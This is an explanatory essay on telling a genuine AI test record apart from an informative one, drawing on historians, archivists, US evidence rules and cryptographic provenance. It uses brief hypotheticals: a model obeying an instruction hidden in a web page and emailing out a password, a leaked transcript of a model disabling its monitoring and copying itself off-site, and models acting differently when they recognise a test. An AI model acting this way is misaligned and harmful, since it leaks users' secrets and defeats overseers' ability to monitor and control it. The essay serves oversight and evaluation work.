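# Genuine Records, Disputed Meaning: Authenticity and Probative Weight in Evidence about AI Safety

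## What is the difference between a genuine record and an informative one?

Evidence about an AI system's safety consists largely of test records. A developer or an outside laboratory gives the system a set of tasks, records what happens, and passes the files to an overseer. An overseer is anyone who must judge the system's safety from those files, such as a regulator, an independent evaluator, a company board or the developer's own safety team. The overseer must determine whether the files are what the developer says they are, and how far they support the claim that the system is safe. People often mistake a firm answer to the first question for an answer to the second.

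Suppose a developer gives a regulator the log of a test in which a language model received 500 harmful requests and refused every one. The file carries a valid digital signature, and nobody has altered it since the test ended. One expert reads the log and concludes that the model is safe to release. Another concludes that it provides very little evidence of safety, because all 500 requests were blunt, single messages in English, whereas the finished product will work for hours at a time with access to a company's email and files. Both experts accept that the log is genuine, so a second signature would not resolve their disagreement.

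### The records

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results by a rule. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour and change their approach as they learn what works.

An evaluation log is the stored record of a test run. The UK AI Security Institute's *eval logs* documentation for Inspect, an open-source testing program, lists the main contents: whether the run succeeded, the task, the model, the time of creation, the settings, and every sample with its input and output. A transcript is the full text of a single run, including the model's messages, its actions (such as running a command or opening a file) and any reasoning it wrote out. An interpretability output is a usable result that researchers derive from the numerical activity inside a model as it runs, such as a score for how strongly that activity resembles the activity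 that accompanies lying.

### The terms

A record is authentic if it is what it is said to be, such as the log of a particular model from a particular test. Integrity is narrower and means only that the record has not changed since it was made. A log can have integrity without being authentic, for example if an engineer labeled it with the wrong model's name before it was signed.

Completeness concerns the files the overseer has not seen. If the developer ran the test five times and handed over only the run with 500 refusals, that file is authentic and intact, but the evidence is incomplete. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for signed records of AI systems' decisions, links each record to the one before it with a cryptographic fingerprint. Abak warns that even an unbroken stretch of this chain does not prove that the chain is complete.

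Reliability and validity are properties of the test. *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, by the evidence scholar David Schum, describes reliable processes as dependable, repeatable or consistent. A test is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. A scoring program that counts a refusal whenever a reply opens with an apology is reliable, because it returns the same total every time it is run on the same replies. But it also counts replies that apologise and then give the requested instructions in full, so it is a poor measure of refusal.

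Relevance and probative weight depend on the proposition, the exact claim that someone offers the record to support. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that relevance in law is a yes-or-no matter. An item is relevant if it makes the claim at all more or less probable. Probative weight has degrees, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. The 500 refusals are relevant to whether the model is safe, since 250 refusals would have looked worse. The two experts disagree about weight, and much of the disagreement comes from the breadth of the word "safe". The log is good evidence that the model refuses blunt requests like these, but much weaker evidence that it will not misuse somebody's email account.

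### Four links from the file to the claim

To get from a file to a verdict on safety, an overseer relies on four links:

1. The record is what its presenter says it is.
2. It states correctly what happened.
3. The procedure measures what its users say it measures.
4. The measurement bears on the safety proposition.

Schum draws the same kind of chain. He starts with evidence that an event occurred, which he strictly distinguishes from the event itself, and then reasons from the event through two intermediate conclusions to the hypothesis at issue. Each step can be doubted. Schum notes that the number of steps is partly a matter of convenience, because a critic can always split one step into two. Four steps are enough to separate the failures that matter most for AI tests, and any one step can fail while the other three hold.

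The first link can fail without anyone lying. In one of Schum's examples, a blood test gives an alarming result, a second test does not repeat it, and the testing service apologises because someone had put the patient's name on another person's results. The test itself may have been accurate, and the result would have mattered a great deal to the person whose blood it was. In AI testing, a misnamed folder could cause 500 refusals by last month's model to be attributed to this month's model, and a signature that the developer added afterwards would still verify.

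The logging software provides an example for the second link. In its release notes for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports that truncated logs, which used to open as though they were empty, now raise an error. Before this correction, an overseer could have opened an authentic file from a well-designed test and seen a run in which nothing had happened. That error was accidental, but Abak describes a deliberate version, in which a producer who holds a valid signing key issues a well-formed, correctly signed report that is false. In *Assessing the Believability of Evidence*, Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016) warn intelligence analysts more generally that having evidence of an event does not entail that the event occurred.

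A record can also be authentic and correct while the test behind it measures the wrong thing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* documentation shows a sample that the scorer marked as incorrect on one attempt because the model had trouble forming a proper function call, the structured request a model makes to use a tool. The mark accurately records the score, but it doesn't measure what the model knows. In a test for dangerous abilities, reading it that way would understate the danger, because a formatting error looks like inability. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which developers check a detector of unsafe behaviour only against the detector's own labels. They can then measure agreement very precisely and still miss the unsafe states altogether.

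The two experts disagree about the last link. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, holds that evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period that produced it. It therefore recommends that evaluators record, beside each piece of evidence, the model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and several other components on which the result depends, along with a review date. A later change does not void all the evidence. Depending on the size of the change and on what the evidence relied on, it may call for a note in the file, human review or a new test. Giving a chat model access to email is a large change by any such standard. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The first expert can fairly answer that a habit of refusing probably carries over to some extent, so the log keeps some weight, but how much is an empirical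 question that the file alone cannot settle.

Missing records weaken this last link too. Every file the overseer has may be authentic, correct and the product of a valid test, yet 500 refusals in the best of five runs bear on the proposition quite differently from 500 refusals in the only run. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is a useful checklist here, since it judges test evidence by how representative the data are, whether others can reproduce the procedure, and how much of the system's real use the test covers.

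An example with invented figures shows how much authentication can help. If an overseer gives each of the four links a 90% chance of holding, provided the links before it hold, the whole argument has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of holding. Perfect authentication raises the first link to 100% and the total to 0.9³, or about 73%. If the overseer instead gives the last link only a 30% chance, as the second expert might, perfect authentication raises the total from about 22% to 24%. Real overseers will rarely have figures this exact. The totals are also the chance that this argument works, not the chance that the model is safe. If a link breaks, the model may still be safe, but the overseer can no longer use this log as a reason for thinking so.

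### Genuine or doubtful, strong or weak

A record can be genuine or not, and strong or weak as evidence, so four combinations are possible. In the table, "strong" means that the record would shift belief a lot if it were genuine.

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | An outside evaluator's own transcript, in which the release version, with its planned tools, obeys an instruction hidden in a web page and emails out a password | The signed log of 500 refusals, offered as proof that the model is safe to run a company's email |
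| Doubtful | An anonymous post of a transcript in which a company's unreleased model switches off its monitoring and copies itself to an outside server | A cropped screenshot of an unnamed chatbot's reply, "I want to be free" |

The password transcript, though a single run, outweighs 500 refusals because it shows that a leak can happen, which no finite number of refusals can rule out. Under *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), a specification for recording tests of AI systems that act through tools, once valid evidence shows that a behaviour occurred, later runs without it do not erase the entry. Under the specification, the hidden instruction alone shows only that someone attempted an attack. The overseer needs evidence of the model's own action, here the sent email, before concluding that the attack worked.

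Further work on the origin of the log of refusals is wasted effort. The regulator would do better to spend the money on a test with email access switched on.

The leaked transcript calls for the opposite. Anyone could fake such a text in ten minutes, but if it is real, it may be the most important document the regulator sees that year. Its doubtful origin is therefore a reason to investigate. The regulator can ask for the original log, look for the run in the company's billing and monitoring records, and order the company to delete nothing in the meantime. A denial from the company would not settle the matter, because, as *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) puts it, "Self-attested evidence is not verifiable evidence." Nor should the regulator treat the seriousness of the contents as evidence that the transcript is real. Schum recalls a document that purported to record a deal between Saddam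 Hussein and parties in Niger over nuclear materials. It would have been weighty evidence if genuine, but it was a rather clumsy forgery.

The screenshot is a low priority because, even if it is genuine, it shows only that some model produced that sentence in response to a prompt nobody can see.

### Historians and archivists

Historians drew this distinction long before computers kept logs. Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos set it out in their 1898 manual, *Introduction to the Study of History*. In external criticism, the historian checks where a document came from, who wrote it, and whether it has survived in its original state. In internal criticism, the historian then examines what the author meant, whether he believed it, and whether he was justified in believing it. To show the need for external criticism, Langlois and Seignobos cite the forger Vrain-Lucas, who supplied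 a collector named Chasles with signed autographs of Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene. Their example for internal criticism is a signature on the report of a meeting, which shows that the signer agreed to the report but does not show that he attended the meeting.

Langlois and Seignobos were especially wary of the word "authentic", which historians had borrowed from the courts. It refers only to origin, they wrote, but it "inspires a degree of respect which disposes us to accept the contents" without discussion. They recommended breaking a document into its separate statements and examining each one, since a genuine document can contain both true and false statements. A transcript of an AI test needs the same treatment. The line recording that the model opened a file and the line in which the model explains why it did so are equally genuine, but the reasons to doubt them are very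 different.

Archivists defined their terms more precisely when records became electronic. Luciana Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), calls a record authentic when it is the document it claims to be, and reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact it is evidence of. Scientists use "reliable" to mean repeatable, but for Duranti reliability depends only on how complete the record's form is and how closely its making was controlled. Proving later that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable, so a seal or time stamp adds nothing to the reliability of an electronic message that someone dashed off under no particular procedure. Duranti wrote that "authentic, unreliable records are of no use", and she thought that the makers of electronic records were spending their effort on the wrong problem.

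The InterPARES 3 Project's *Intellectual Framework* (2008), from an international research programme on preserving digital records, keeps both of Duranti's terms and adds accuracy, the degree to which a record's contents are correct, truthful and free of error. Under this framework, a record is authentic only if it has kept its identity and integrity over time. A glossary from InterPARES Trust, a later stage of the programme, adds that only analysis of the contents can establish accuracy.

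A modern evaluation log meets the archivists' standard fairly well, because software writes it automatically, in a fixed form, at the time of the events, with the model and settings attached. But the archivists' terms cover only the first two links. The apology-counting scorer would still leave an authentic, reliable and accurate record of its own scores, which is all those terms require.

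## How do courts separate genuineness, reliability and weight?

The archivists' terms cover nothing beyond accuracy, but courts must also decide whether a method works and how much weight to give its results. In the United States, the Federal Rules of Evidence assign these decisions to different people and set a different standard for each.

A lawsuit based on the earlier example shows how the rules work. The developer releases the model that refused 500 harmful requests, and a customer puts it in charge of their company's email. The model obeys an instruction hidden in a web page and sends a password to a stranger. The customer sues, and the developer offers the signed log as evidence that the model was safe. Lawyers call the party that offers a piece of evidence its proponent and the other side the opponent.

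A judge must find the log admissible before a jury can consider it. The jury then decides how much weight to give it.

| Question | Main rules | What the proponent must show | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the item bear on the case? | 401 | It makes a fact that matters at all more or less probable | Judge |
| Is it what the proponent claims? | 901(a), 104(b) | A reasonable jury could find that it is | Jury |
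| Is an expert's method sound, and did the expert apply it soundly? | 702, 104(a) | More likely than not, yes | Judge |
| How much does it count? | None | No fixed threshold | Jury |

In a trial without a jury, the judge does both jobs.

### Relevance

The log of refusals easily passes Rule 401's yes-or-no test of relevance. A judge can still exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its probative value. This is an exception to the division of labour between judge and jury, since the judge has to estimate the evidence's weight before the jury sees it. The customer could argue that jurors will mistake "500 out of 500" for a safety score covering email work. But the word "substantially" favours admission, and a judge would probably admit the log and let the customer's lawyer explain what it leaves out.

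### Authenticity

Under Rule 901(a), the proponent must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item "is what the proponent claims it is". The judge doesn't have to be convinced. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), prosecutors wanted to show that a man accused of selling stolen videotapes had earlier sold stolen televisions. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge had to decide only whether a jury could reasonably find it more likely than not that the televisions were stolen. That standard comes from Rule 104(b), which governs evidence whose relevance depends on another fact, and courts apply it to authenticity too.

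Rule 104(a) covers most other preliminary questions, such as whether an expert is qualified. Under it, the judge must be persuaded that the fact is more likely true than not, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). Suppose the judge hears both sides and thinks there is a 40% chance that the log is genuine. If Rule 104(a) governed authenticity, she would exclude the log. Under Rule 901(a), she must treat it as authentic enough to admit if reasonable jurors could put the chance above 50%.

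The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the Rules, says courts often confuse the two standards. Some have treated a requirement that belongs under Rule 104(a) as a condition under Rule 104(b), which makes it easier to meet. The Committee proposes to write the more-likely-than-not standard into Rule 104(a). It would also drop "conditional" relevance from Rule 104(b), because all relevance depends on some condition. The proponent of any item would have to show that a jury could reasonably find it relevant. This change would leave the *Huddleston* standard in place. U.S. Courts (2026) reported in September that the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting, had unanimously approved the proposals for public comment.

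### Certified records and copies

Until 2017, a party usually had to call a witness to authenticate a computer record if the other side would not agree that it was genuine. Two additions to Rule 902 now allow a written certification from a qualified person instead, provided the opponent gets notice and a fair chance to challenge it. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. Technicians usually check such copies with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. If the copy's hash matches the original's, the two are almost certainly identical.

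According to the committee notes to both rules, a certification establishes only authenticity, and the opponent can still object on other grounds, such as relevance or hearsay. In the example for Rule 902(13), certification shows that a spreadsheet came from the computer, but the opponent can still argue that the information in it is unreliable. In the example for Rule 902(14), prosecutors offer data copied from a hard drive, and the defendant can accept that the copy is perfect but still dispute that he put the data there.

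The developer's engineer could therefore certify that the testing program generated the log and that the copy in court matches the original. The customer could accept this and still argue that the scorer counted some harmful replies as refusals. A court would treat even a perfect chain of custody as establishing only that the log is authentic.

### Gaps in the chain of custody

Courts rarely demand a perfect chain of custody, the documented sequence of who held an item and when. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a cocaine case about laboratory certificates, the Supreme Court repeated the general rule that gaps in the chain normally affect the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility. Prosecutors do not have to call everyone who handled the drugs.

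How much custody evidence a court requires depends on the item. In *United States v. Cardenas* (1989), another cocaine case, a federal appeals court said that a witness can authenticate a unique, hard-to-alter object simply by identifying it. Powder looks like other powder, and someone could swap or contaminate it. For such items, the proponent needs a chain of custody complete enough to make substitution or tampering improbable, but it doesn't have to rule out every possibility.

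An unsigned text transcript resembles the powder, because anyone with access can change a line without leaving a visible trace. Suppose the developer's log sat for three weeks on a shared server where 40 employees could edit it. If the engineer had recorded its hash on the day of the test, those three weeks would hardly matter. Without the hash, a judge might still admit the log if the engineer testified that it looks like the file she saved. The customer could then question her about the three weeks in front of the jury. If the customer showed that someone had changed the file in that time, the judge might conclude that no reasonable jury could find it to be the original.

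Custody rules apply only to the items a party offers. To learn whether the developer had left out other runs, the customer would have to request them in discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can demand relevant documents from the other.

### Who decides what the item has to be?

Authenticity depends on what someone claims an item is. Johnson (2025), in *What Authentication Requires*, argues that judges and scholars have given much thought to how a proponent proves authenticity but very little to what the proponent must prove. The phrase "what the proponent claims it is" has two readings.

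Johnson illustrates them with the California case *People v. Walker*. Prosecutors charged Deonte Walker with a murder committed with bullets about nine millimetres wide. Police never found the gun, but they found photographs of handguns on Walker's phone, including one of him holding what looked like a nine-millimetre weapon. His lawyer objected that nobody had shown the guns were real, let alone that one was the murder weapon. The appeals court upheld the use of the photographs, which prosecutors had authenticated "as just that––gun photos found on defendant's phone."

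Johnson calls this the descriptive reading, under which the proponent has to support only the claims it makes. Under the prescriptive reading, the proponent must support every fact on which the item's relevance depends, whether or not it claims that fact. Applied fully, the prescriptive reading would have required evidence that one of the photographed guns was the murder weapon, and the prosecution had none. Most courts seem to use the prescriptive reading, usually without noticing they have made a choice. In one Connecticut case, a witness claimed only that he had downloaded and printed some Facebook messages from his own computer. The court still required evidence that a particular woman had written them, and showing that they came from her account was not enough.

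Johnson favours the descriptive reading as closer to the rule's text. Under that reading, a proponent can make authentication easy by claiming very little. The developer could claim only that the log is "the file our testing program wrote on 3 March", which the engineer can quickly support. Claiming that the log contains "500 answers from the model we released" would require evidence about which model was running. The developer may choose the modest claim, but a log that nobody has tied to the released model does little to show that the released model was safe. Johnson also treats reliability as a separate condition of admissibility for all evidence, so a modest claim would not exempt the log from it.

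The prescriptive reading protects jurors who might take "authenticated" to mean more than the witness said, but it brings arguments about what an item proves into a stage meant for settling what the item is. In *Walker*, the photographs could have had some relevance even if they showed a different gun, because they suggested that Walker had access to weapons of the right kind. A court that required proof that they showed the murder weapon would have excluded them, even though that was only one of the ways they might matter. On either reading, anyone told that a record is authentic needs to find out which claim about it was checked.

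### The rule that asks for an accurate result

Rule 901(b) lists ways to authenticate an item, such as testimony from a witness who knows what it is. Most concern where a particular item came from, but Rule 901(b)(9) allows "evidence describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result." A proponent who uses it to prove that a printout is genuine must therefore show that the machine works properly.

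In *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried argues that the rule should be repealed. The other methods authenticate one piece of writing, audio or video, whereas Rule 901(b)(9) concerns a system that can generate any number of them. In his view, whether such a system works is a question of scientific validity and should not be decided under the low standard of Rule 901(a), which requires the judge to ask only whether a jury could reasonably find the system accurate.

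In October 2025, Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the Advisory Committee's memos as its Reporter, conceded that the rule is "problematic" because it mixes authenticity with reliability. But he advised the Committee not to consider repeal for now, because he regarded deleting a rule as a major step and thought courts might still need this one for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines. In November 2025 the Committee agreed that the rule was an odd fit but left it unchanged.

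To see how much would change without Rule 901(b)(9), the *Texas Law Review* essay examined federal opinions that discussed the rule between January 2020 and April 2026. There were only 19, 12 in civil cases and seven in criminal ones. Almost all the disputes involved computers, phones, GPS or similar devices, and none involved Capra's scales or blood pressure machines. Courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19 cases. The proponent had relied on the rule in just two, and courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in ten of the other 17. Thirteen of the 19 opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the item.

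The essay concludes that repeal might disrupt little. That is plausible for the kinds of evidence in the sample, but written opinions are a poor guide to routine practice. If nobody objects to a reading from a set of scales, no judge writes an opinion about it. The essay acknowledges that the rule may still help authenticate readings from simple machines, even though none appear in the sample.

Some of the opinions mix the question of genuineness with that of reliability. In a dispute over a roof, a Louisiana court relied on an earlier appeals court statement that a party authenticating Google Earth images would have to establish the program's "reliability and accuracy". A New York court declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages as a group, partly because the government's certificate did nothing to show that the information was reliable. A Mississippi court held that data on a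 UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating, because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

The rule can therefore cause errors in both directions. Imwinkelried worries that a doubtful system could pass under the low standard for authenticity. In the cases above, courts instead made authenticity harder to establish by requiring proof of accuracy. A Google Earth image may be exactly what Google Earth displayed even if it shows the roof in the wrong place. In the customer's lawsuit, a party could use Rule 901(b)(9) to argue that the refusal log is not authentic because its scorer miscounts, but that objection belongs under the rules for reliability.

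### Expert evidence

A log means little to most jurors without someone to explain it, so the developer will probably call an expert. Rule 702 governs expert testimony, and courts interpret it largely by following three Supreme Court cases from the 1990s.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, comparisons of chemical structure and a new analysis of earlier human studies. The lower courts excluded this evidence under a 1923 test that asked whether scientists generally accepted a technique. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced that test. Trial judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid, and the Court suggested some factors to consider:

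- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

Judges call evidence that passes this inquiry "reliable". In *Daubert* the Court explained that it meant trustworthiness based on scientific validity, a standard the apology-counting scorer would fail. Scientists usually use the word to mean repeatable, and Duranti uses it to describe a properly made record.

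The testimony must also fit the question in dispute. In the Court's example, knowledge of the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark but, without further evidence, not whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night. The same sound science can therefore be admissible to prove one claim and inadmissible to prove another.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned whether experts' data supported their conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker with lung cancer, blamed his exposure to PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in electrical transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with massive doses. Joiner was an adult, his exposure was far smaller, and he had a different type of cancer. The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions,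 and the Supreme Court upheld the decision because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered." An expert's assertion that the data support the conclusion is not enough.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on skill and experience. After a minivan's tyre blew out, killing a passenger, an experienced tyre analyst inspected the tyre by sight and touch and concluded that a defect was the cause. His rule was to blame a defect unless he found at least two of four signs that the owner had misused the tyre. The Court accepted that inspecting tyres can be a sound method in general, but the trial judge had reason to doubt that this analyst's version could identify the cause of this blowout, and nothing in the record showed that other experts used his rule. The Court said that judges may use the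 *Daubert* factors flexibly, but that an expert must be as rigorous in court as in ordinary professional work.

Rule 702 now contains much of this case law. As amended in December 2023, it requires the proponent to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case. This standard of proof already applied, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that the amendment put it into the text because many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight, leaving juries to deal with flaws that judges should have ruled on.

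Judges still leave some flaws to the jury. In *Daubert* the Court said that the proper ways to attack shaky but admissible evidence are cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof. If an expert's method passes Rule 702, the opponent can argue that the testimony deserves little weight, and the jury can ignore it altogether.

### The Daubert factors applied to the refusal test

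In the customer's lawsuit, the developer's expert might offer two opinions based on the log: that the model nearly always refuses blunt harmful requests in English, and that the model could safely run a company's email.

Anyone with access to the model can easily test the claim about refusals by writing new requests of the same kind and counting the refusals. The claim that the model is "safe to run email" cannot be tested until the expert says what would count as a failure. Sending a password to a stranger is an obvious candidate, but the model had no opportunity to do that in the 500 requests.

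Peer review is of limited help. If the developer wrote the requests itself and kept them private, outsiders have had no chance to find their flaws. A published set would have faced more criticism, but the model might have seen it during training, so a high score might show only that the model had learned to refuse those particular requests.

A scorer's average error rate may not apply to the replies in a particular log. Suppose a second language model did the scoring, and that people checked it beforehand on 200 replies they knew to be harmful. It wrongly counted ten of them as refusals, an error rate of 5%. If its errors are independent, the chance that it would miss two harmful replies in the log is 5% × 5%, or one in 400. But suppose also that only 12 of the 200 replies opened with an apology, and that all ten errors were among those 12. If the developer's model opens every reply with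 an apology, the relevant error rate is about 83%, and the chance of missing two harmful replies is about 69%. The 83% is a rough figure because it comes from only 12 replies, but it is a far better guide to this model than 5%. An expert who quoted only the average would have trouble showing that they had applied the method reliably to the facts of the case.

Standards matter because small choices in how a test is run can change the total. The judge would want to know whether the developer wrote down beforehand what counted as a refusal, how many attempts the model had at each request, and whether anyone could repeat a run after a bad result. The expert could probably show that AI developers generally accept refusal tests as a measure of refusals, but it would be much harder to show that they accept them as a measure of safety with email.

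If the scoring problem proved minor, the judge could reasonably admit the opinion about blunt requests and exclude the opinion about email. The data cover only single messages, so, as in *Joiner*, there is a gap between the data and the conclusion about email. Further evidence, such as a study showing that refusal scores predict behaviour with tools, might narrow the gap. The expert's long experience of testing models would not be enough without an explanation of how it leads to the conclusion.

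### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses. It is unclear whether it also applies when a party offers a program's conclusion directly, or through someone who only ran the program. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), which carries the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, which no rule squarely prevents.

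The Advisory Committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The Standing Committee voted on 10 June 2025 to publish it for comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The draft required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

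The Committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Many commenters objected to the rule or its wording:

- The Justice Department argued that the rule "would serve little purpose", because existing rules already applied to AI evidence, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported.
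- The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, liked the goal but argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.
- One submission in the January hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) called for standards written for machines, so that readers would not have to translate rules about human experts.
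- Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" covered too much.

The rule also had defenders. Grimm and Grossman (2026) wrote to the Committee in support because so many other comments were negative. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Commenters also disagreed about whether AI output should be admissible only with an expert to explain it, or whether good validation tests could take the expert's place. According to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, Richard Sullivan, a judge on the Committee, had said at an earlier meeting that there might be no witness able to explain how a machine learns. He said this would not make the machine unreliable but would put it beyond the usual *Daubert* analysis.

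In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules rewrote the draft to cover the products of "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. The new version sets out the four requirements in full and requires the proponent to give the other side reasonable notice. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" a judge may rely on other proof. The Committee gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The new version also replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

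The draft note to the revised rule separates genuineness from reliability more sharply than Rule 901(b)(9) does. A certification under Rule 902(13) would not be enough to admit AI output that amounts to expert opinion. Judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators had access to it, and what records it keeps and deletes. Reliability is a stricter test than Rule 901(b)(9), so output that met it would automatically satisfy that rule. The Committee also recognised that jurors may find it hard to discount evidence from a machine that nobody can cross-examine. It suggested that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

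Rule 707 would probably treat the replies and the verdicts in the refusal log differently. The model's 500 replies are events in the case, and the developer offers them, like film of a crash test, to show what the model did. The scoring model's 500 verdicts are closer to expert opinions. If the developer offered them through an engineer who had only started the program, Rule 707 would require proof that the scoring was reliable.

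Bellin would fill the gap by treating statements by AI as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them as proof that it is true, but it has many exceptions. Bellin argues that courts could use the rule and its exceptions to sort good AI evidence from bad. The Committee thinks the rule is a poor match because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That objection is reasonable, but some exceptions already admit statements without cross-examination when the circumstances make them trustworthy. Bellin's proposal therefore depends largely on whether judges can identify comparable circumstances for machines.

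### Deepfakes and the October meeting

AI also creates a problem of authenticity, because anyone can now fabricate a convincing recording or document. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a Rule 901(c) to deal with this. To force an inquiry into whether an item is a deepfake, a party would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The item's proponent would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) normally requires. A company that called a leaked transcript of its model's behaviour fake would therefore need to produce evidence of fabrication before the transcript's proponent had to meet the higher standard.

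The Committee has kept this draft in reserve because courts have seen so few cases. Only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Deepfakes may be rare in court, or lawyers and judges may have failed to notice some of them.

The Committee chose not to republish Rule 707 in May either, and planned to consult technical experts on both drafts in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission for the October 2026 symposium, describes its purpose as deciding whether the rules are necessary and, if so, how to write them. On 16 October IBTimes UK still described judges as considering changes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"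 the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. Neither draft is in force. The *Texas Law Review* essay says the revised Rule 707 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, because it needs another round of public comment.

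## What can secure provenance prove about an AI evaluation?

Courts usually accept an engineer's testimony or a written certificate to authenticate a log. Cryptography can provide stronger proof. With the right records, a developer can tie a published safety score to a specific set of model files and a specific test, and outsiders can check the connection without relying on the engineer. But even perfect record-keeping doesn't rule out every fault, and the most serious is that the developer may have left out other runs.

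### From the weights to the published figure

Suppose the developer of the refusal test publishes the figure "100% of harmful requests refused". Tracing that figure back to a particular model involves eight stages.

| Stage | What the developer has to record | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | A hash of the weight files and the numerical precision used | Nobody can tell which model answered |
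| Settings | Standing instructions, level of randomness, length limits, active safety filters | A separate filter may have done the refusing |
| Prompts | The exact text of all 500 requests | A "repeat" of the test may use easier requests |
| Tools | The tools, permissions and network access the model really had | A supposedly sealed test may have run on an open network |
| Sampling | Attempts per request, random seeds, retries after errors | The best of ten attempts may pass for the first |
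| Log | Every input and output, with times and errors | Nobody can match replies to requests |
| Scoring | The scorer's version, its instructions and its verdict on each reply | Nobody can recheck a doubtful verdict |
| Published figure | The logs included, those left out and why, and the formula | "100%" may describe a hand-picked subset |

If the record of each stage contains the hashes of the records it depends on, a reader can trace the published figure back to the model's weights. Running the test again can't fully replace these records, because a large model can give different replies even with the same random seed. This can happen when the hardware groups requests differently, which changes small rounding errors.

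The first row is a problem for outside evaluators who reach a model over the internet. They see only the model's name, and the developer can change the weights behind that name at any time. Unless the developer provides further proof, the evaluators' records depend on its statement about which weights they tested.

### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and public logs

A hash lets a developer commit to a file without showing it. The developer can publish the hash of its secret weights today, and an inspector who sees the weights next year can confirm that they are the same ones. This assumes that nobody can construct two files with the same hash, which is a safe assumption for the standard function SHA-256, and that the developer cannot quietly replace the published hash. If a file is short or predictable, the developer must also mix in random characters before hashing it. Otherwise, if the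 file contains only "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches.

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed exactly these contents. To attribute the signature to the developer, an overseer must assume that the key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen it.

To get a trusted timestamp, the developer sends a file's hash to an outside service, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. If the service is honest and its clock is right, the file existed by then, though it may be much older. An overseer would want the test plan timestamped before the first run, to rule out the possibility that the developer invented the scoring rule after reading the replies. But a developer could timestamp ten plans and later present the one that suits the results.

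An append-only log makes that trick visible. Each new entry depends on the hashes of earlier ones, so nobody can delete or reorder old entries without changing the log's latest hash. If the developer has to enter every plan in a public log under its own name, the other nine will appear there too. Outsiders must keep copies of the latest hash and compare them, or the log's operator could show different people different versions without being caught.

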